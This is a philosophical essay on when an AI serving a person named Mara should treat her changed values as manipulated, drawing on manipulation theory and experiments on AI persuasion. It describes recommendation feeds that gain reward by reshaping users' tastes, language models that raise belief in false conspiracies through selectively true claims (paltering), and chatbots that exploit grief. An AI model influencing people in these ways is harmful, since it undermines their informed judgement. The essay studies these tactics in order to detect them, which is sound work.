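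Love and loyalty are among the feelings most likely to change what people value for its own sake. Someone can love a forest, or feel loyal to a dead parent, without being wrong about any fact, so an AI that looks only for factual mistakes will often have no reason to object to the changes these feelings cause. To judge whether the love or loyalty is inappropriate, the AI will again need its own view of what deserves them.

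### Films of forests and real forests

Both the video feed and the month in the forest led Mara to pay a lot of attention to trees and little to earthquakes. If unequal attention is a mistake, she made it in both cases, and the account would wrongly count the month in the forest as manipulation. Noggle and Cohen disagree about a similar case, in which cafeteria customers choose a salad because it is at eye level. Noggle thinks they make a mistake, since the salad's position is no reason to eat it. Cohen replies that people have limited time and attention, so it is sensible for them to focus on what is in front of them. Cohen's view fits the month in the forest better, because nobody can come to know a place well without neglecting other places for a while.

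The two experiences may still have taught her different things. A recommendation system tuned for watch time will probably favour spectacular films, with golden light and rare animals, over films in which nothing happens for an hour. Mara might come to love old forests for qualities they seldom have. A month in a real forest would also include rain, boredom and insects, so a love that survived it would rest on a more accurate picture. The AI could therefore distinguish the cases without judging what forests are worth, and could suggest that she visit one. But if the films were accurate, or if she visited and loved what she found, the account would give no reason to distrust the feed's influence.

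On this account, the friend who argued with Mara clearly did not manipulate her, since Mara heard balanced evidence and the best case for relief. The relatives' case is the least certain of the clear cases, because the AI can't be sure that Mara made a mistake when she came to agree with them. The chatbot is manipulative if Mara's grief misled her, but less clearly so if she treats the forests as a duty to her father.

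### What the AI can check

The evidence the AI needs depends on which version of the account it uses. If manipulation depends on the influencer's standard, the AI would need to know a lot about the influencer. In Noggle's example, Smith makes Jones very angry. To tell whether Smith acted manipulatively, we would have to know how angry Smith thought Jones ought to be, how angry Smith thought Jones already was, and what effect Smith expected to have. Noggle concludes that society should encourage people to feel guilty about their own manipulation instead of trying to punish it.

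Looking for mistakes behind Mara's new value is much easier. The AI can ask her what she believes about forests and relief, compare her answers with the facts, and tell her what she has missed. It doesn't need to know anyone's intentions, though it may still not know which beliefs changed her mind. However, this approach can't distinguish manipulation from honest error. If her friend had innocently passed on a wrong figure about how fast old forests are disappearing, the AI would find the same mistake as if the campaigner had invented it. This may not matter much for serving Mara, because she would want to know that the figure was wrong whoever gave it to her.

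An influencer who knew what the AI was looking for could avoid causing any mistakes it would recognise. In one of Cohen's examples, Daphne wants Gabby to choose D over A. Gabby is indifferent between them, so Daphne persuades her to choose B, then C, and finally D. Each step is reasonable, and Gabby never notices the plan. Cohen concludes that Daphne has manipulated her without leading her into a mistake.

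Someone could try the same with Mara, starting with forests that protect villages from floods, then moving on to the animals that live there, and only later suggesting that forests matter for their own sake. If the facts were accurate at every stage and she heard the other side, the AI would have nothing to correct. This is a gap if Cohen is right that step-by-step influence can be manipulative. But an influencer who has to avoid lies and obvious omissions can't use some of the most effective ways of misleading her.

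The AI must also decide which of Mara's values to examine. Her commitment to disaster relief may have begun with a television appeal that exaggerated how many lives a small donation could save, or with guilt about her own comfortable life. If the AI searched only for mistakes behind her new love of forests, it would probably find some, and correcting them would tend to push her back towards relief. To be neutral, it would have to examine her commitment to relief just as closely, including beliefs she formed before the AI began working for her.

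## Carelessness about reasons, and whether a machine can manipulate

Some philosophers think the influencer's attitude is what separates manipulation from honest error. They think this attitude is often less sinister than a plan to lead someone astray, since many manipulators just want something and don't much mind how they get it. This makes the philosophers' accounts relevant to software, which can influence millions of people without anything like a human schemer's plan.

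### Manipulating without meaning to

In *Manipulativeness*, the philosopher Marcia Baron treats being manipulative as a vice of character in Aristotle's sense. For Aristotle, a virtue lies between two opposite vices, as courage does between cowardice and rashness. Manipulative people go too far in how, when and for what ends they try to influence others. People with the opposite vice hold back helpful advice, or let a drunk guest drive home.

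The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this is enough to identify manipulation. Coercion also takes influence too far, as does pressing good arguments on someone who has the right to decide for herself and has made clear that she doesn't want to hear them. If Mara's friend had kept sending her sound papers about forests after she asked for some peace, the friend would have been annoying but probably not manipulative.

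Baron's later work is more useful here. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia, Baron argues that manipulation needs only the aim of getting someone to do what one wants, "together with recklessness" about how one does it. Manipulators needn't be aware that they have this aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who buys extravagant presents for relatives she thinks pay her too little attention. The presents make them feel guilty. As Manne tells the story, Joan is plausibly manipulating them without consciously intending to make them feel guilty. Manne also suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

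We call some small children manipulative, and some adults for whom manipulation has become a habit. That would be hard to explain if manipulation required a conscious intention, as someone might say to deny that Joan manipulates anyone. Mara's relatives may be like Joan and believe they are only telling her how hurt they feel. If Baron and Manne are right, that belief wouldn't rule out manipulation, and Mara's AI wouldn't have to show that they had a plan.

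### Klenk's argument against trickery

Michael Klenk makes this sort of carelessness the definition of manipulation. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, begins by attacking what he calls the trickery view, which is Noggle's early account of manipulators as people who try to lead others astray. Klenk offers three kinds of counterexample:

- Pressure: Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats his lunch. He wants her to eat, and he isn't trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion.
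- Hijacking: a politician makes sexist remarks so that his opponents will get angry, because their anger will win him undecided voters. Anger is a reasonable response to sexism. Another politician cares nothing for the environment but wins office by giving good arguments for protecting it.
- Paternalism: a school cafeteria manager arranges the food so that students will pick healthier dishes. The manager wants them to eat better, not to choose badly.

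Klenk argues that if anyone's thinking goes wrong in these cases, it is a side effect and not the aim. A defender of the trickery view could reply that the environmental politician gets voters to break some further norm, such as one against acting on insincere influence. Klenk answers that this comes close to defining manipulation as getting people to break a rule against being manipulated. The politician, not the voters, breaks a norm about how to influence other people.

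These examples are not equally strong. Noggle can answer the pressure example with his later Mistake Account, since the target acts against her own judgement. The environmental politician is the hardest case for him because the voters make no mistake, but many people would call the politician a hypocrite rather than a manipulator.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk gives the definition in two parts. People manipulate someone if they

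1. aim to get her to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
2. disregard whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have to do, think or feel it.

Klenk compares manipulators to bullshitters as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes them. A liar cares what the truth is, because he wants to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Similarly, Klenk's manipulators may give good reasons if reasons work, but would use something else if it worked better.

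A picture or a display of emotion can reveal reasons, as an argument can, by helping someone see why something matters. An influencer also doesn't have to care about other people's goals to avoid manipulating them. A marketer whose poster lists the real benefits of a new medicine needn't care about everyone who walks past it. But parents who are sure that a child has good reason to wear a coat may still manipulate the child if they don't care whether their method makes that reason clear.

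*Interpersonal Manipulation* adds the condition that the method would actually reveal reasons. Read literally, this means that any honest teacher whose explanation confuses the class is a manipulator. The two-part definition is better because it omits this condition.

The main objection is that the definition covers too much, since many sellers don't care whether their methods help customers see reasons to buy. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation, as he defines it, is not always wrong. But if half the shops Mara has visited have manipulated her, the AI learns very little from finding that someone has manipulated her.

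### The influencer's idea of a reason

Accounts that focus on the influencer have trouble with sincere fanatics, whom Noggle's standard can excuse. In *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024), the philosopher Micha Werner argues that such an account can't ignore whether the influencer's beliefs about the target are valid. Noggle leaves it unclear whether influencers must have tried to put themselves in the target's place, and Werner proposes requiring this.

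Werner criticises Noggle, but Klenk's account has a similar weakness. A campaigner might be convinced that nothing matters as much as forests. He takes great care to show Mara what he regards as her reasons, using harrowing footage of animals in a forest fire, and leaves out earthquakes because he honestly thinks they would distract her. He has a very narrow idea of what reasons are, but he isn't careless about them.

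If the account required the campaigner to be right about Mara's reasons, her AI would need its own view of what forests are worth. Something like Werner's requirement might avoid this. The AI could ask whether the campaigner tried to see the choice as Mara saw it, for instance by finding out why she cared about disaster relief and answering the doubts she raised. Whether he did this is a separate question from whether he was right about forests.

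### Systems without clear intentions

Suppose a company builds an algorithm that tests different content, layouts and notifications, and keeps whichever lead people to buy more or stay longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says such an algorithm could easily come to use tactics that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Philosophers disagree about what to call these tactics when no person chose them.

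Manipulation could be defined without requiring any intention, but such a definition risks including the many ways people affect each other by accident. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a short version of an argument by Jessica Pepp and colleagues, gives the example of Daniel, a man whom someone unwittingly floods with a desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. This bypasses his reasoning, but the person hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues still think that a revised account without intentions could include algorithms and exclude cases like Daniel's.

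One can instead keep the requirement and conclude that machines can't manipulate. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, points out that standard accounts presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, which often can't be found when an algorithm selects what people see. Graff concludes that manipulation is the wrong way to analyse much online influence and looks at people's autonomy instead. This position is consistent and doesn't imply that such influence is harmless.

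There are also compromise views. According to the encyclopedia, Pepp and colleagues hold that machines can manipulate in a looser sense, although manipulation in the fullest sense requires intent. Sven Nyholm calls the influence of such machines "manipulation-like". These distinctions may matter for blame, but they make little difference in the case of Mara's AI. People who drink from a contaminated well need the same treatment whether or not somebody poisoned it on purpose.

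Another possibility is that an algorithm is manipulative if its designer didn't take enough care to stop it from influencing users in manipulative ways. This gives regulators someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't explain which ways of influencing people are manipulative. It also implies that if two teams built identical feeds, and one had tried hard to prevent manipulation but failed while the other never tried, only the second team's feed would be manipulative, even though Mara would have watched the same films on either.

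Klenk's account fits machines more directly if we can apply the idea of carelessness to them. A later version, in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024), helps by defining manipulation as influence aimed at a goal where the purpose of revealing reasons doesn't explain the choice of means. We can often explain why a system uses a certain means without attributing a state of mind to it. Klenk's example is the meditation app Headspace, which sends messages called "Mindful Moments". The messages are manipulative if the designers would have sent them to make people open the app more often, even if they gave nobody a reason to be mindful.

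Klenk also wondered whether machines could aim to reveal reasons, given that most of them couldn't even grasp causes. That doubt is much less convincing now that language models can explain which considerations support a conclusion and which count against it, and developers can train them to do so. Whether a given system does this because it helps people understand, or only when it keeps them talking, depends on what its developers rewarded.

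### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) consider systems that manipulate people although their designers never wanted them to. They describe four features that a definition of manipulation might include and ask how to measure each, but they don't settle on a definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it gets in training. To look for incentives, researchers can draw a diagram with arrows from the system's choices to their effects, and from those effects to its reward. Suppose the feed is rewarded for the time Mara spends watching. If one arrow runs from the choice of film to her tastes, and another from her tastes to her watching time, the feed can increase its reward by changing her tastes. A system can also pick up manipulative habits from its training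 data, so checking what the developers rewarded isn't enough. A language model, for example, might learn guilt-tripping from novels. A system that has an incentive to influence people may still not do so, because it may lack the data or the ability to discover how.

Carroll and colleagues use intent to pick out systems that reliably act on such incentives. They mean that we can understand the system as planning or reasoning about how its behaviour will affect some objective, not that it has a mind. Under one proposal they discuss, a system intends an action if it had alternatives and none was better according to its own model of the world and its own goals. This is hard to check because many systems have no explicit model that anyone can read. Another approach is to change the system's circumstances and see how it adapts. If Mara stopped responding to forest films and the feed found another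 way to produce the same change in her, the change would look less like an accident.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask people whether they are aware of this, but people may misunderstand the system, and the question may encourage them to say that it influenced them. A more indirect measure is how well people understand how the system works. By that measure most recommendation systems are covert, since even their designers don't fully understand them. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because an influence that people notice but don't accept would be coercion. The relatives' threats are a counterexample, because they were open but fell short of coercion.

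The last feature is harm. On one definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. To apply this to a recommendation system, we would have to decide what to compare it with, such as random videos, a competitor's app or no app at all. We would also have to decide which changes in a person are bad for her, and Carroll and colleagues expect that to be politically contentious. Some researchers avoid the issue by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but then software that chooses maths exercises to help pupils learn would count as manipulative too.

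Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance what they want from a system, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking them later whether they approve of how they have changed. But a company that earns more when people stay longer may not like the answers. Also, people who are asked later will judge the change by their changed values.

### How a feed could change Mara's tastes

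Suppose that when Mara installs the video app, she watches a mixture of cookery, news and nature films for 30 minutes a night. If the feed showed her mostly forest films, she would be a little bored at first and watch for only 25 minutes. But after a month she would have acquired a taste for them and would watch for 45.

A feed that maximises tonight's watch time will stick with the mixture, because 30 minutes is more than 25. Over 180 nights, though, the mixture yields 5,400 minutes, while a month of 25-minute nights followed by five months of 45-minute nights yields 7,500. A feed that maximises the six-month total therefore gets more watch time by changing what she likes, even if nobody at the company knows or cares about forests.

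This is why Carroll and colleagues emphasise how far ahead a system optimises. They report that many platforms seemed to be considering a switch to long-term measures, partly to reduce clickbait. The switch might do that but create a subtler problem. Even a feed that optimises only for tonight's results isn't entirely safe. If engineers regularly compare versions and keep whichever has the best results over several months, they may select one that changes people's tastes, even though none was optimised to do so.

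The example also helps distinguish the feed from the month in the forest. The feed may have shown Mara those films because of what they would do to her, whereas the forest would have looked the same whoever came to stay. The forest would have been more like the feed if a tourist board had rerouted the paths every week based on which routes brought visitors back.

But the feed's objective rewards Mara's enjoyment of watching forests, not her decision to move her foundation's money from disaster relief to buying them. So the objective could explain why she came to like the films, while the change in her values could be a by-product. The incentive doesn't prove that the feed caused even the change in taste, since Mara may already have been growing fond of forests and the feed may have been responding to that.

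### What Mara's AI would gain

Klenk's account sorts the clear cases well. Mara's friend gave her balanced evidence and time to think, as someone who wanted her to see the reasons would. The relatives used a threat that revealed no reason to value forests, and apparently didn't care that it revealed none. If the chatbot learned from users' approval to bring up forests when Mara missed her father, then a wish to show her reasons doesn't explain the timing, whether or not anyone had identified her grief as a weakness. Nobody chose the month in the forest as a way of influencing her. Whether the campaigner manipulated her depends on whether he selected his facts because they would help her understand or because they would persuade her.

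The test also favors neither forests nor relief, at least until we ask whether the influencer was right about what counts as a reason.

Evidence is still hard to get, but less so for machines than for people. Nobody can read the relatives' minds, whereas a company has usually written down what it trains its system to maximise. Researchers with access to the system could also run Klenk's test as an experiment, which they couldn't do with a family dinner that has already happened. They could give a copy of the feed many pairs of films to choose between, each with one informative film and one that is emptier but harder to stop watching. If it nearly always chose the emptier one, that would be good evidence that it doesn't select films for what they help people understand.

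Mara's AI probably won't have that access. Carroll and colleagues note that almost all popular platforms keep their recommendation systems secret, and that Twitter published parts of its algorithm but not the trained model's weights, the part an audit for manipulation would most need. Companies have little reason to allow research that might embarrass them. A company that knew about the test could also change its stated objective from watch time to user satisfaction, and users might be very satisfied with a feed that had changed their tastes.

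Klenk's account has a deeper limitation. It concerns influencers and, as Klenk acknowledges, doesn't explain what it is to be manipulated, which is what Mara's AI has to find out. Klenk's chapter *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* offers a separate answer, that an injustice explains manipulated behaviour. An injustice needn't involve anyone's intentions, so on this view technology can manipulate people. But the AI would then have to work out what a video company owes its viewers, which may be no easier than working out what happened to Mara.

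Carelessness is also no better than other motives as a guide to whether Mara was misled. The feed might show her a scrupulous documentary about both causes purely for watch time, while a conscientious teacher might unknowingly show her one with staged scenes. If the AI can watch both films, it should rely more on their content than on why Mara was shown them.

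## Whether sound argument is enough, and whether it is needed

If the content of an influence is a better guide than the motive behind it, perhaps Mara's AI only needs to check whether good arguments changed her mind. The AI can examine an argument more easily than an intention, and argument is the standard example of legitimate influence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has claimed that influence is not manipulative as long as it involves the target's rationality, though *Why having one’s rationality openly exploited might be considered manipulation* (2014) disputes this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) treats rational persuasion as fairly benign, because it succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny.

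The AI could turn this idea into a rule, accepting a new value if sound argument produced it and distrusting it otherwise. The rule would be wrong if sound arguments can lead people astray, or if people can legitimately come to value something without an argument.

### Eight true facts

Suppose Mara wonders what share of old forests shelter species that live nowhere else. She thinks it is either 60% or 40%, and that both are equally likely. Biologists have surveyed 20 old forests and found such species in eight. The campaigner describes those eight surveys accurately and never mentions the other twelve.

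A survey is 1.5 times as likely to find unique species if the true figure is 60% as if it is 40%. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, Mara should therefore multiply her odds on the higher figure by 1.5 for each survey that finds them. After eight such surveys her odds are 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1, and she is 96% confident that most old forests shelter unique species.

Each survey that found nothing should divide her odds by 1.5. If she had heard about all 20, she would have multiplied her odds eight times and divided them twelve times. They would have ended at about 1 to 5, or 16% confidence.

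The campaigner said nothing false, and Mara updated correctly on the assumption that the eight surveys were a fair sample, which she had no reason to doubt. But if she had known there were 20 surveys and the campaigner would report every favourable one, she could have worked out the results of the other twelve and reached 16%. So the same eight facts can inform or mislead her, depending on what she knows about how the campaigner chose them.

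### Rational manipulation

The campaigner may not be cynical. He might think that the twelve other surveys were too short to find rare insects, and that Mara would give them more weight than they deserve. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this kind of influence "rational manipulation". In Breakey's main example, Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice and knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her position. She thinks he would be wrong to draw that conclusion, so she keeps the facts to herself. She rationally manipulates him if five conditions hold:

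1. She aims to persuade him of a thesis.
2. She believes that the thesis is true and rationally justifiable.
3. She knows of some true information that he might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves this information out because she fears it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

Breakey argues that Anna has done something wrong even though she has given Bob good reasons for something she believes. Bob agreed to a discussion and presumably wants to judge all the evidence he would consider relevant. Anna is more convincing because she seems to be giving him the whole picture, and her method would stop working if she told him about it. She has also put her own judgement in place of his, although people value making up their own minds as well as being right. And if Anna is mistaken, she has lost the chance for Bob to correct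 her.

Breakey doesn't object to emphasis, or to leaving out weaker points when time is short. The listener's expectations also matter. Jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them, and customers know that salespeople will praise the product. But some situations are unclear. If your best friend sells cars, you might expect frank advice about which to buy, while your friend might feel free to act as a salesperson.

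Like the hidden-influence account, this definition makes the campaigner's case depend on whether Mara knew he was a campaigner. But even if she knew, she may not have realised how much he left out, so her AI still couldn't rely on her new view.

Breakey also points out that rational manipulation is harder to resist than a catchy jingle. Someone who suspects that a jingle has influenced them can stop and think the matter through. Mara can still reach the wrong answer however long she thinks about the eight surveys, because the campaigner's manipulation works through her reasoning.

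### Persuading people with facts

Recent experiments suggest that AI systems persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The largest, which the International AI Safety Report cites, had 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with these participants for positions on 707 political issues. They tried eight strategies, including storytelling and framing an issue in moral terms. Presenting facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Simply telling the models to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point.

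Hackenburg and colleagues then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. They rated 81% as accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in elections. More than 2,300 people in the United States exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The model moved them two or three points out of 100 towards its candidate, and about a third of this effect remained a month later. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic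 drugs, the effect was more than ten points. Supplying facts was one of the best predictors of success. The researchers had told the models to stick to the facts, but some claims were inaccurate, especially those supporting right-leaning candidates.

An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain says that neither study claims false information is more persuasive than true information. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. The falsehoods may just be a by-product of saying so much.

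However, listeners don't seem to notice them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people. AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

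The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05). This may be because people treat the number of arguments as a sign of how strong the case is, much as Mara did with the surveys. That is reasonable when the arguments are a fair sample, but a persuader's arguments seldom are.

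### Misleading people with the truth

Mara's AI could check each claim and discount the false ones, but this would not expose a campaigner who says only true things. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, come close to testing this tactic. They asked each of 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a language model argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. When allowed to lie, the standard version of GPT-4o raised belief in the theories by about 12 points. When told to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief by 4.6 points.

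The model did not follow this instruction perfectly, and about 6% of its relevant claims were false. But even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about five points. Costello and colleagues think the model was paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, it could emphasise suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them. They conclude that the "local" truth of each claim may be only weakly related to the "global" truth of the conclusion.

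In the same experiment, when the model had to be accurate, arguing against the theories lowered belief by 11 points, more than twice the effect of arguing for them. Part of the difference arose because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and sometimes argued against it. So requiring true claims gives true conclusions an advantage, but doesn't guarantee that people will reach them.

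### Arguments that are persuasive but wrong

An argument can also mislead someone without hiding any facts. Wei Dai feared this might happen when a well-meaning AI searches through many arguments. Suppose an AI tells Mara that a thousand-year-old forest takes a thousand years to replace, while a school that collapses in an earthquake takes one year. The AI adds that we should save what is hardest to replace, so forests should come first. The facts are right and the principle sounds sensible, but the argument compares the forest only with the school building and ignores the children inside, who cannot be replaced.

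Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study included a small search of this kind. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, trained to predict changes of opinion, chose the one it rated most persuasive. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The most advanced models gained only about 0.6 points in persuasiveness. So choosing arguments for their effect can make them less accurate even if nobody wants to deceive, although the drop here was small. A wider search with a better predictor might have a larger effect.

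The researcher who replied to Dai that people can catch such errors through explicit reasoning added that it has worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai accepted that people with enough time, and friendly company to discuss things with, might eventually reach the right judgements, but perhaps only the small fraction who are especially good at explicit reasoning.

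The experiments give each side some support. People's failure to notice false claims favours Dai. But in Costello and colleagues' first experiment, arguing against a conspiracy theory changed belief by 40 points or more in 16% of people, while arguing for one did so in only 7%. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. This suggests that better arguments can undo the damage if somebody provides them.

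These results come from short conversations, typically about 14 minutes long in the study with the debaters. Mara thought about her friend's arguments for weeks and knew the best case against them, so the reply to Dai is more convincing for her. The reply is still less reassuring for values than for conspiracy theories. A fact-checker can identify invented evidence about chemtrails, but to find the fault in the argument about the school, Mara or someone else has to think of the objection about the children, and they can't look up whether it is decisive.

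### Political attitudes and deeper values

None of these experiments shows that a conversation can change what someone cares about for its own sake, since they mostly measured agreement with a statement or support for a candidate. The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the comparison with human persuaders, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Values usually last longer than that, although repeated conversations might have a more lasting influence than one.

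People's actions aren't a reliable sign of deeper change either. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 people in the United Kingdom to support causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of two experiments, a conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But giving people facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing opinions and the least effective for getting signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

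The study that included debaters found something similar for charitable giving, when AI competed with professional fundraisers to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised about 15 pence more per person, but four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. So if Mara sent money to a forest charity straight after talking to a chatbot, her AI should not assume her values had changed. The chatbot might have prompted her to act on a concern she already had.

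### Reasoning from what one already cares about

An AI that could recognise every misleading argument might still be wrong to accept only the changes of value that arguments produce. An argument for caring about something seems to need a premise about what matters. Someone who cares about animal suffering can reason their way to caring about animals' habitats. It is harder to see how anyone could reason their way to a value unconnected to anything they care about now.

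The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if they could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from motives they already have. These motives include loyalties, personal projects and emotional reactions as well as desires. The deliberation must not depend on false beliefs. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink the petrol.

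One of Williams's examples is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family want him to join the army because the men of the family have always been soldiers. He hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. His family can call him selfish or wish he were different, but if Williams is right, they can't truly say that he has a reason to join.

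Williams's account is about what reasons are, but Mara's AI could adapt it to judge which changes of value are legitimate. The AI would accept a new value whenever she could reach it from her old ones by sound deliberation. For example, Mara's compassion for people who lose their homes might lead her, with some imagination, to care about animals that lose theirs. With this test, the AI would respect her starting point and would not need to know what forests are worth.

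It matters whether Mara must have reasoned her way to the new value or whether it is enough that she could have. She might have been able to reason from love of her father to care for the forests, perhaps because he was happiest there. If that is enough, the AI would have to accept the chatbot's influence as legitimate, even though she never reasoned that way. If she must have done the reasoning, it becomes doubtful that the month in the forest was a legitimate influence, because she came to love the place without deliberating about it.

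One could reply that deliberation includes imagination. Williams thought that people can discover new desires by vividly imagining what something would be like, and that there is no sharp limit to what counts as deliberation. But if living somewhere for a month counts, it is hard to see why watching films for several months would not.

### Conversion, and words that sound like arguments

John McDowell, in *Might there be external reasons?*, replied that someone may have a reason that no deliberation from their present motives would reveal to them. A good upbringing teaches people to see that certain things matter, such as another person's embarrassment. Someone who lacks this sensitivity may have no motive that an argument for it could appeal to. They might still acquire it later through something like conversion, and then see a reason they had all along. McDowell does not think such a change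 must be irrational just because reasoning did not bring it about.

Conversion in this sense can be secular and gradual. *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion* gives the example of two people in the same situation, one of whom thinks friendship demands help while the other sees only an opportunity. If the second comes to see the situation as the first does, different facts now strike him as important, though he may not have learned any new ones.

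This fits the month in the forest very well. Mara knew that people cut down old forests, and then she came to see why that might matter. But someone who joins a cult may also say that they used to be blind and can now see. McDowell can answer that only one of these people sees things correctly. That may be true, but Mara's AI could tell which one only if it had its own view of what matters.

The philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreements in belief from disagreements in attitude. Two people might agree on every fact about forests and earthquakes and still care about them differently. With no facts left to prove, they could change each other's minds only through non-rational means such as tone, example and emotive language. If Stevenson is right, a rule that accepts only argument would exclude most changes in people's basic values.

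Stevenson also showed how non-rational influence can look like argument. In *Persuasive Definitions* (1938), he observed that many words both describe something and express a feeling about it. A persuasive definition changes what the word describes but keeps the feeling. Suppose people admire anyone who is "cultured", meaning well read and familiar with the arts. A critic who cares more about imagination says that true culture is imaginative sensitivity. Listeners who accept this may start to admire imaginative people, although the critic has given them no reason to.

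A campaigner could do the same to Mara by telling her that *real* disaster relief means preventing the worst disasters, and that the worst is the extinction of a species. After so many years, she has warm feelings about disaster relief, and the definition transfers them to forests. In a transcript, this would look like a definition followed by a valid inference. The AI could look out for words like "real" and "true", but it would be wrong to reject every change that involved them. A teacher who tells a class that real courage includes admitting fear is also using a persuasive definition, and the children may be better off for it.

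### Learning what something is like

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) offers another reason why argument may not be needed. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, such as how durian tastes. Some experiences also change what people care about most, and having a child often does both.

Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say that being a vampire is wonderful and that you can't understand it until you try. You can't work out how much you would value that life, because you don't know what it is like. It is also unclear whether you should judge it by your present values or by those you would have as a vampire. Paul suggests that people can make such choices by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

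If Paul is right, no argument could have conveyed to Mara what it is like to live in an old forest. It would be unreasonable to ask her to justify her love of it to someone who had never been there, or to her former self. But the vampires would say the same about their new lives. An experience can teach people something about what they come to value, or it can merely change them so that they value it, and the people who have had the experience may find it hard to tell which happened.

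Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes a more gradual change in which the person plays a larger part. Callard's example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music but doesn't yet. She can't yet be acting out of love for the music, and if she only wanted an easy grade or to impress people, she would be missing the point of the class. Callard says she acts on a "proleptic" reason. She has a vague idea of why the music is worth loving, knows this idea is inadequate, and expects to understand the music's value better later. Until then she may need other motives, such as chocolate she promises herself for staying awake through a symphony.

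Proleptic reasons account for a kind of change that Williams and Paul leave out. The student is working towards a value that she can only partly grasp. She is doing more than working out what follows from her present values or letting an experience change her. The researcher Nora Ammann has since applied Callard's idea to how AI can change people's values.

If Mara went to the forest because she suspected she was failing to appreciate something, she was like the music student. Her new love would be partly her own achievement, even though she could not have justified it in advance. But if she went there for a rest and fell in love with the place by accident, Callard's account wouldn't explain why the change was legitimate. Most people come to love some things this way, and it doesn't seem any worse than coming to love them on purpose.

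Proleptic reasons are also easy to exploit. An aspiring music lover has to trust that her teacher understands something she doesn't. A cult leader asks for the same trust, and can explain away every doubt as a sign that the follower isn't ready yet.

### What the argument rule gets wrong

The rule gives the right answer about Mara's friend, whose arguments were sound and whose evidence was balanced. But it also allows the campaigner's selected facts, since each was true and Mara reasoned well from what she heard. The numerical example shows why that is a mistake if she didn't know how the campaigner chose the facts.

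The AI could improve the rule by also requiring that Mara hear the main facts on the other side. The friend would still satisfy it. But the new requirement is about what the influencer left out, so adding it means accepting that sound argument is not enough.

Mara's month in the forest fails even the amended rule, because nobody gave her an argument and she still can't offer one. An AI following the rule would refuse to spend money on forests even if she later learned good arguments for them, because those arguments weren't what changed her mind.

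### Argument, or experience freely sought

An obvious repair is to accept changes that come from argument or from experience that the person freely sought. Mara chose to spend a month in the forest, so the change it caused would be legitimate. A change caused by her relatives' nagging would still not be, because the nagging was neither an argument nor an experience she sought. The rule also covers Callard's music student, who signs up for her class.

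However, people also learn what matters from experiences they would have avoided. Someone who nurses a dying parent may become much more patient with strangers. If a flood had stranded Mara in the forest for a month, she could have come to love it in the same way. It would be strange for her AI to respect her love of the forest only if she had chosen to go.

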